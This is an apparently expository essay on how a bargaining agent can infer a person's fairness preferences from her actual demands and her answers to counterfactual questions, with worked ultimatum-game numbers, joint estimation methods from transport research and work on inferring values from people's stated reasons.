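Paying a bargainer to answer honestly does not work if the honest answer would cost her more than she is paid. Suppose a seller delivers coffee to a café every week. She asks 900 for a delivery that costs her 700, and the café owner, who would pay up to 1,000, agrees. He then asks, "What would you have offered had I refused?" Her honest answer is 800. If she gives it, he can refuse 900 next week and wait for 800, which would cost her 100 a week, half her profit.

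So she has a reason to answer "900, that's my final price." An agent that applied the formula would give her a *w* of 1. A seller who really never lowers her price would give the same answer. The café owner knows this, and if he expects every seller to say "900", he learns nothing from the answer.

Suppose instead that he had refused and she had come down to 800. He might then ask what she would have charged the following week if he had accepted. If she says 950, he learns that agreeing quickly leads to higher prices. In either case, she is safer saying that his reply would have made no difference.

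In the rival method that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues tested, the proposer plays extra rounds with the agent as responder. A real proposer would have a reason to bluff in these rounds too, if she thought the agent would remember her demands when it bargained against her. To get honest answers, the agent would have to convince her that these rounds are separate from the real game and that no future opponent will see them.

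Whether an opponent's software could exploit an honest answer depends on how well it bargains. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had language models negotiate ten terms of a car sale, such as price, delivery date and warranty. In some runs, one side received a ranked list of the other side's priorities. The models recognized these priorities early in their reasoning but did not reliably benefit from them. When only the seller had the list, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side had one, because the seller tended to accommodate the buyer. Requiring the models to plan what to ask for in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

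This offers the coffee seller little reassurance. The experiments used two models from 2025, and newer ones may bargain better. The list also ranked priorities across many terms, while her answer is a single price, which even an unskilled buyer can use.

### When the agent bargains for her

A proposer usually has a reason to tell the truth to an agent that works for her. If person B's answers lead the agent to mistake her for A, it will demand 500 among people who expect an even split, instead of the 575 she wants. She loses 75 whenever a responder would have accepted the higher demand.

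The coffee seller's trust should depend on who else can see her answers. A company might run agents for both her and the café owner, or keep her answers and later sell them. In either case, she has the same reason to bluff as when the café owner asks her himself, and a promise of secrecy helps only if she believes it.

She may also doubt that the agent will do what she wants even if it knows her values. In Cosentino and colleagues' car negotiations, each model had exact weights for its own side's preferences, yet the final deals followed the first price proposed much more closely than they followed those weights. With such an agent, she might gain very little by answering the query carefully.

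Honesty is harder to ensure when one agent serves several people. Suppose three co-owners of a business have *V*s of 600, 650 and 850, and their agent adopts the average, 700. The second owner would prefer 650, and she can bring the average down to that if she convinces the agent that her *V* is 500. Her lie need not be obvious. If her *w* is 0.5, she demanded 725 when *N* was 800 and would have demanded 600 if *N* had been 550. If she answers 538 instead of 600, the agent will calculate a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.25, which are consistent with both 725 and 538.

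The agent could use the middle value instead of the average. If everyone answers honestly, the result is then 650, which is what the second owner wants. The first owner cannot lower it by understating her *V*, and the third cannot raise it by overstating his, because each is already on that side of the middle. This protects the agent from that kind of lie but ignores how far the third owner's wishes are from the others'.

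### When she wants to look fair

A proposer who has nothing to fear from the asker may still care what the asker thinks of her. Being generous with hypothetical money makes a good impression at no cost, which is one explanation for why dictators often give more when they aren't paid. Suppose B would have demanded 588 after a rejection but says 525 because it sounds more considerate. She loses no money by saying so at the time, but 525 is also A's answer, so the agent will now bargain for B as if she were A.

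In front of her employer, B might instead want to seem tough and say that a rejection would not have moved her from 650. The agent would then assign her a *V* of 650 and a *w* of 1. Since people with those values exist, the answer would not look suspicious.

Keeping answers private might not solve this, because the evidence that privacy changes behavior is mixed. Bolton et al. tested whether dictators give money because the experimenter can see what they do, and found no support for the idea. But their dictators were dividing real money, and someone who gives up nothing by answering generously may care more about who hears the answer. Privacy also can't remove people's wish to think well of themselves. The agent can at least tell B what it will do with her answer, such as "If you say 525, I will demand 500 for you when people expect an even split. Is that what you want?" She then has to weigh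 the impression she makes against the 75 she might lose.

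## Combining stated answers with observed choices

A proposer can answer a counterfactual preference query honestly and still be slightly wrong. Person A, with a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5, demanded 650 when *N* was 800 and would have demanded 525 if *N* had been 550. Suppose she answers 545 instead. Her demand then seems to change by 105 when *N* changes by 250, so the agent calculates a *w* of 0.58 and a *V* of (650 − 0.42 × 800)/0.58, or about 541. An error of 2 percent of the sum makes a proposer who wants an even split look as if she cares slightly more about money than about fairness.

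| A's answer | *w* | *V* | What the agent would demand for her at *N* = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 525 (accurate) | 0.50 | 500 | 500 |
| 545 | 0.58 | 541 | 524 |
| 565 | 0.66 | 573 | 548 |
| 585 | 0.74 | 597 | 572 |

An error of 20 in A's answer becomes an error of 24 in the agent's demand when the agent bargains at an *N* of 500. The error doesn't affect the agent's demand at an *N* of 800, because the agent has seen what A demands there.

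If A errs in the other direction and answers 505, the equations give a *V* of 443, which the model doesn't permit. The agent then chooses the permitted combination that fits best, a *V* of 500 and a *w* of 0.5, which happen to be her true values. So even if people like A are as likely to answer too low as too high, the agent will overestimate their *V* on average.

### A model with two kinds of error

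The two-equation solution treats an answer as if it were as reliable as a demand made for money. A statistician would instead estimate *w* and *V* from all of a proposer's demands and answers together, and allow for the answers being less accurate:

actual demand = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*N* + *e*

stated demand = *wV* + (1 − *w*)*N* + *b* + *u*

Here *e* and *u* are random errors with separate variances, σₐ² for actual demands and σₛ² for stated ones. The term *b* is her hypothetical bias, which is positive if she overstates her demands. If the errors are independent and follow normal distributions, the agent looks for the values that maximize the log-likelihood, which measures how well they explain the data. Leaving out a constant, it is:

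−½ Σ [ln σₐ² + (*d*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)²/σₐ²] − ½ Σ [ln σₛ² + (*s*ⱼ − *p*ⱼ − *b*)²/σₛ²]

The first sum covers her actual demands, *d*ᵢ, and the second her answers, *s*ⱼ. In both, *p* is the demand that *w* and *V* predict at the relevant *N*. Because the formula divides each squared error by its variance, noisier data get less weight. If the standard deviation is 10 for actual demands and 40 for answers, an answer gets a sixteenth of the weight of an actual demand.

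Her answers alone can't separate the bias from her values, however many she gives, because *b* is added to *wV* in every answer. If *w* is 0.5, a *V* of 500 with a bias of 20 predicts the same answer to every question as a *V* of 540 with no bias.

If the bias is constant, one actual demand is enough to separate them, as in the earlier correction that used two questions. But if she overstates more after an imagined rejection than after an imagined acceptance, the agent needs actual demands at different values of *N*. For example, if a responder later rejects her demand of 650, which lowers *N* to 625, and she then demands 563, the two demands give a *w* of about 0.5 and a *V* of about 500. The agent can then calculate that she would have demanded about 525 at an *N* of 550, so her answer of 545 was about 20 too high.

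By that point, the agent no longer needs her answer to find *w* and *V*. Its estimate of her bias is useful mainly if other people have a similar bias, and an estimate from one person is poor. If actual demands and answers both have errors with a standard deviation of 20, the estimated bias has a standard deviation of about 36. An experimenter could reduce this to about 3.6 by averaging over 100 such proposers. The agent could then subtract the average bias from the answers of people it has watched only briefly, though it would still be wrong about anyone whose bias is unusual.

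### Actual and stated travel choices

Transport researchers developed this kind of joint estimation for a similar reason. Faster ways of traveling often cost more, so people's actual trips may not show how much they would pay to save an hour. Actual trips also can't show how people would use a service that doesn't exist yet. In a survey, researchers can vary time and cost separately and describe new services, but people may not do what they say.

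Moshe Ben-Akiva and Takayuki Morikawa combined stated intentions with observed choices in *Estimation of switching models from revealed preferences and stated intentions* (1990). They studied how commuters choose to travel and concluded that stated intentions help predict behavior if the analyst properly corrects for their biases and errors.

Morikawa, Ben-Akiva and Yamada set out the method in full in *Forecasting Intercity Rail Ridership Using Revealed Preference and Stated Preference Data*. A rail operator ran 26 trains a day between two districts, four of them with high-grade cars at no extra fare. Those four were always full, and the operator wanted to know how many bus and car travelers would switch to rail if it upgraded more trains. The researchers surveyed travelers about the trip they were making and asked them to rank rail, bus and car in several hypothetical situations, such as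 one with 13 high-grade trains a day.

In their model, a traveler gives time and cost the same weights in actual and stated choices, just as a proposer's demands and answers would share the same *w* and *V*. Each kind of data has its own constants for the general appeal of rail and bus, which absorb some of the bias, and a scale parameter allows the two kinds to differ in random noise. The researchers estimated all the parameters together by maximizing the sum of the two log-likelihoods.

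The stated choices were about as noisy as the actual ones, but the constants differed significantly, possibly because of bias or because the stated data came only from bus and car travelers. The estimated value of an hour saved on a business trip was about 1,500 yen from actual choices, 400 yen from stated choices and 560 yen from both together. These figures are rough because none of the travel-time coefficients behind them was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

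The assumption that people make the same trade-offs in both kinds of choice looks doubtful here. Separate models had log-likelihoods of −149.25 for the actual choices and −271.18 for the stated ones, a total of −420.43, while the joint model had −427.59. On a standard test, a loss of fit that large would occur by chance about 2.5 times in 1,000 if the assumption were true. The test overstates the evidence, because many travelers answered several questions and their answers were not independent, but the result is still a reason for caution. If a proposer's answers and demands come from different trade-offs, a joint model will produce a compromise that describes neither.

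Morikawa and colleagues used the constants from actual choices to make forecasts. They predicted that 13 high-grade trains a day would add about 289,000 rail trips a year, while making all the trains 10 percent faster would add only 12,000. The model reproduced rail's current share of trips almost exactly, but this doesn't test the forecast, because constants fitted to actual choices guarantee such a match. The estimated effect of high-grade trains came entirely from stated choices, so the actual choices could not show whether people had exaggerated it.

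### Checking the answers against later behavior

In *Modification of Stated Preference Mode Choice Models to Improve the External Validity*, Fujiwara and Sugie compared stated answers with later behavior. They surveyed 224 people in a suburb of Hiroshima two months before a new rail station opened there in August 1989, and again three months after. In the first survey, 37.8 percent of the answers favored using the new station, but only 22.8 percent of people later used it. Some of the services described in the survey may have been better than the real one, so exaggeration may not explain the whole gap.

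Fujiwara and Sugie then tried several ways of correcting a model based on the stated answers. One adjusted the model's scale and constants to fit the choices people had actually made before the opening. Another used a follow-up question about how much cheaper or faster rail would have to be for the person to switch. If someone had said yes to a service that was both slower and more expensive than these limits, the researchers changed the answer to no. The table shows how well each model predicted what people did after the opening.

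| Data used | Correct predictions (%) | Wrongly predicted to go by rail (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated answers only | 55.0 | 32.4 |
| Stated answers, adjusted to earlier actual choices | 54.1 | 16.7 |
| Stated answers, corrected by the follow-up question | 59.0 | 20.7 |
| Both corrections | 58.6 | 16.2 |
| Earlier actual choices only | 58.1 | 16.2 |

The adjustment to actual choices halved the number of people wrongly predicted to go by rail but did not make predictions for individuals more accurate. That may be good enough for a rail company, which needs the total, but an agent that will bargain for one person needs an accurate prediction for that person. The follow-up question did improve individual predictions, but only to about the accuracy of a model that ignored the stated answers.

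Predicting that everyone would keep traveling as before would have beaten all of these models. It would have been right nearly 90 percent of the time, because only about one person in nine changed. Similarly, if an agent is going to bargain where *N* is close to what a proposer has already faced, her last demand there is probably a better guide than any model of her values. Her answers become useful when *N* will be very different from that.

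Both transport models also give everyone the same weights for time and cost, apart from differences such as whether a trip is for business. Brownstone, Bunch and Train (1999), in *Joint Mixed Logit Models of Stated and Revealed Preferences for Alternative-fuel Vehicles*, let the weights vary from person to person, which fitted California households' actual and stated choices of cars much better. A joint model of many proposers would have to give each proposer her own *w* and *V*, and perhaps her own bias.

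### When people's reasons conflict with their choices

In a joint model, the agent gives more weight to whichever data are less noisy, usually the actual demands. Liscio and colleagues take nearly the opposite approach to estimating values from written reasons, giving priority to what people say about their choices when it conflicts with the choices themselves.

Their data come from a survey that the Dutch municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân held in April and May 2020 to help it plan its energy policy. The 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six options, such as leaving energy to the market or generating it on a large scale in a few places. They could also explain their choices, and 876 wrote a total of 3,229 motivations. Annotators marked the values in these texts, and the researchers used the five most common: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation, and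 self-determination.

Liscio and colleagues compared five ways of ranking these values for each participant:

- **Choices only.** Each value scores the points that the participant gave to options for which it is relevant. A value counts as relevant to an option if at least 20 motivations, from all participants together, mention it for that option.
- **Motivations only.** Each value scores one point every time the participant mentions it.
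- **Tie-breaking.** The ranking comes from choices, but if two values tie, one that the participant mentions goes above one she doesn't.
- **Motivations over choices.** If the participant's reason for an option mentions one value, but the ranking puts an unmentioned value above it, the program stops counting the unmentioned value for that option.
- **Conflicts between motivations.** The program makes similar corrections when reasons for different options imply opposite rankings.

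For example, suppose a participant gives 60 points to the market and 40 to large-scale generation. Cost-effectiveness is relevant to both, so it scores 100, while leadership is relevant only to the market and scores 60. But she writes a reason only for the market, and it mentions leadership, not cost. Under the fourth method, the program stops counting the market's 60 points toward cost-effectiveness, so its score falls to 40, below leadership's 60.

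To test the methods, two evaluators read participants' choices and motivations and judged which of two values mattered more to each participant. They agreed on only 122 of the 269 comparisons they both made. On those 122, a combination of the last three methods matched their judgment 2.64 times as often as choices alone did. Resolving conflicts between motivations by itself did slightly worse than choices alone.

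This is a large gain over a weak baseline. Cost-effectiveness was relevant to all six options, so the method based on choices ranked it first, or tied for first, for every participant. The evaluators had also read the motivations, which gave an advantage to methods that used them. Nobody asked the participants which ranking was right. Motivations alone did almost as well as the combination, so the result supports using people's stated reasons more than it supports any particular way of reconciling them with their choices.

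Liscio and colleagues also tested a way to choose whom to question. Their program picked the participants whose choices and motivations gave the most different rankings, so that it could check with them whether it had interpreted their motivations correctly. The test used annotators' labels in place of participants' answers to improve a language model that identifies values in text. The strategy did not clearly beat picking participants at random or picking the texts that the model classified with the least confidence. One problem was that it tended to pick people who had written very little. With few motivations, most values tie, and the resulting ranking can differ greatly from the one based on choices because information is missing, even if the person's motivations and choices don't conflict.

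### Should an agent trust reasons more than choices?

Liscio and colleagues base their approach on the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that "valuing is deliberatively consequential". According to Scheffler, valuing something involves more than wanting it. Someone who values privacy is also disposed to treat effects on privacy as reasons for or against an action when those effects matter. If she decides by deliberating, her values should show up in the reasons she gives.

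A person's stated reasons can also distinguish between possible motives for a choice. Someone who installs solar panels may want to protect the environment, save money, or both. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, add that general questions about values often get hypothetical answers that don't match real behavior. They recommend asking people to justify particular things they have done. Stated reasons also matter in a public consultation because citizens have some claim to have the government take them at their word.

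But Scheffler's view only partly justifies what the program does, because it implies that people tend to consider what they value, not that they write all of it down. A participant may leave out cost because she thinks it too obvious to mention, and the program will infer that cost did not matter to her.

She may also not have deliberated at all. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that moral judgments come mainly from intuition, and people who chose between faces gave fluent reasons for choices they had never made. Liscio and colleagues mention Haidt's view but reply that they treat valuing as deliberation to support public participation, not to model how individuals make moral decisions. That is a fair answer for a consultation, where the reasons people are willing to defend matter in themselves, but it doesn't help an agent trying to find out why a proposer demanded 650.

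People can also sincerely hold a value and fail to act on it. If a proposer writes that fairness matters most to her but keeps demanding 700, she may be describing the person she would like to be. An agent that followed her demands would repeat behavior she regrets, while one that followed her stated value might give away money she wants. Liscio and colleagues suggest pointing out the conflict to her and letting her revise her choices or explain further. That seems better than always ranking her answers above her choices or the reverse, provided she has time to reply.

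None of this makes the answer to a counterfactual preference query more trustworthy than an actual demand. When A says she would have demanded 525, she is predicting a choice, not giving a reason for one. Scheffler's argument doesn't apply to such predictions, so the agent should weight them by their accuracy.

### Ask, observe or compromise

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues warn that an agent that ignores ambiguity about a person's values might act unethically or cause great regret. An agent can decide whether to gather more evidence by comparing the effort required with the harm that might result from leaving the ambiguity unresolved.

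Suppose the agent has seen a proposer demand 650 at an *N* of 800 and thinks she is equally likely to be A or B (*V* = 600, *w* = 0.75). It will next bargain for her in ten rounds among people who expect an even split, where A would want it to demand 500 and B would want it to demand 575. Suppose also that she loses 1 for each unit by which the agent's demand differs from the one she wants. If the agent guesses between A and B, it will be wrong half the time, and a wrong guess loses her 75 in each of the ten rounds, so her average loss is 375.

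The agent could ask what she would have demanded if the responder had rejected her demand of 600. A would answer 525 and B would answer 588. Suppose answering costs her 5 in time and effort. The agent could instead have her play one more round herself, at a cost of 20. It would learn more from that round if the responder rejected her demand of 650, because A's and B's next demands would then be more than 40 apart, compared with less than 10 apart after an acceptance. The table assumes that actual demands have random errors with a standard deviation of 10.

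| What the agent does | Cost of the evidence | Chance of picking the wrong person | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses | 0 | 50% | 375 |
| Asks, and answers have a standard deviation of 20 | 5 | 6% | 49 |
| Asks, and answers are also 20 too high, which the agent doesn't know | 5 | 15% | 115 |
| Asks, and answers have a standard deviation of 60 | 5 | 30% | 231 |
| Watches another round after a rejection | 20 | 1% | 31 |
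| Watches another round after an acceptance | 20 | 38% | 303 |

The agent sees the responder's reply to the 650 before it has to choose between asking and watching another round. With these costs, it should watch after a rejection and ask after an acceptance. If her time were worth more, so that an extra round cost 50, asking would be better in both cases as long as her answers were fairly accurate.

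More generally, let *g* be the gap between the demands that the two explanations recommend, and *k* the number of rounds the agent will play. Let *q* be the chance that its best guess is wrong now, and *r* the chance that it will still be wrong after getting the evidence. Evidence that costs *c* is worth getting if:

*kg*(*q* − *r*) > *c*

If the agent will play only one round, with an *N* of 780, A would want it to demand 640 and B would want 645. The agent can demand 642 and be within 3 of the right figure either way. Even a perfect answer would save her only 2.5 on average, so the question isn't worth 5.

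A demand in the middle can also make sense when the gap is large and the agent can't get good evidence. At an *N* of 500, it could demand 537 and miss by about 37 whoever she is. The average miss is the same as with guessing, but the agent avoids any chance of missing by 75. If one large miss is worse for her than two misses half the size, the compromise is better than a guess. If the agent is already fairly sure that she is A, though, a demand near 500 will miss by less on average, and compromising means accepting a larger average miss to rule out the largest one.

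Some decisions allow no compromise between A and B, such as when the agent must accept or refuse a final offer that A would accept and B would refuse. In that case, the agent should leave the decision to her when it can.

The calculation also assumes that she is either A or B. If she answers 650, she is 62 above what B would have said, or about three times the standard deviation of 20. B is closer than A, but the agent shouldn't assume she is B. She may ignore the norm, or she may have repeated her last demand to get the question over with. Watching her play after a rejection would help the agent find out which.
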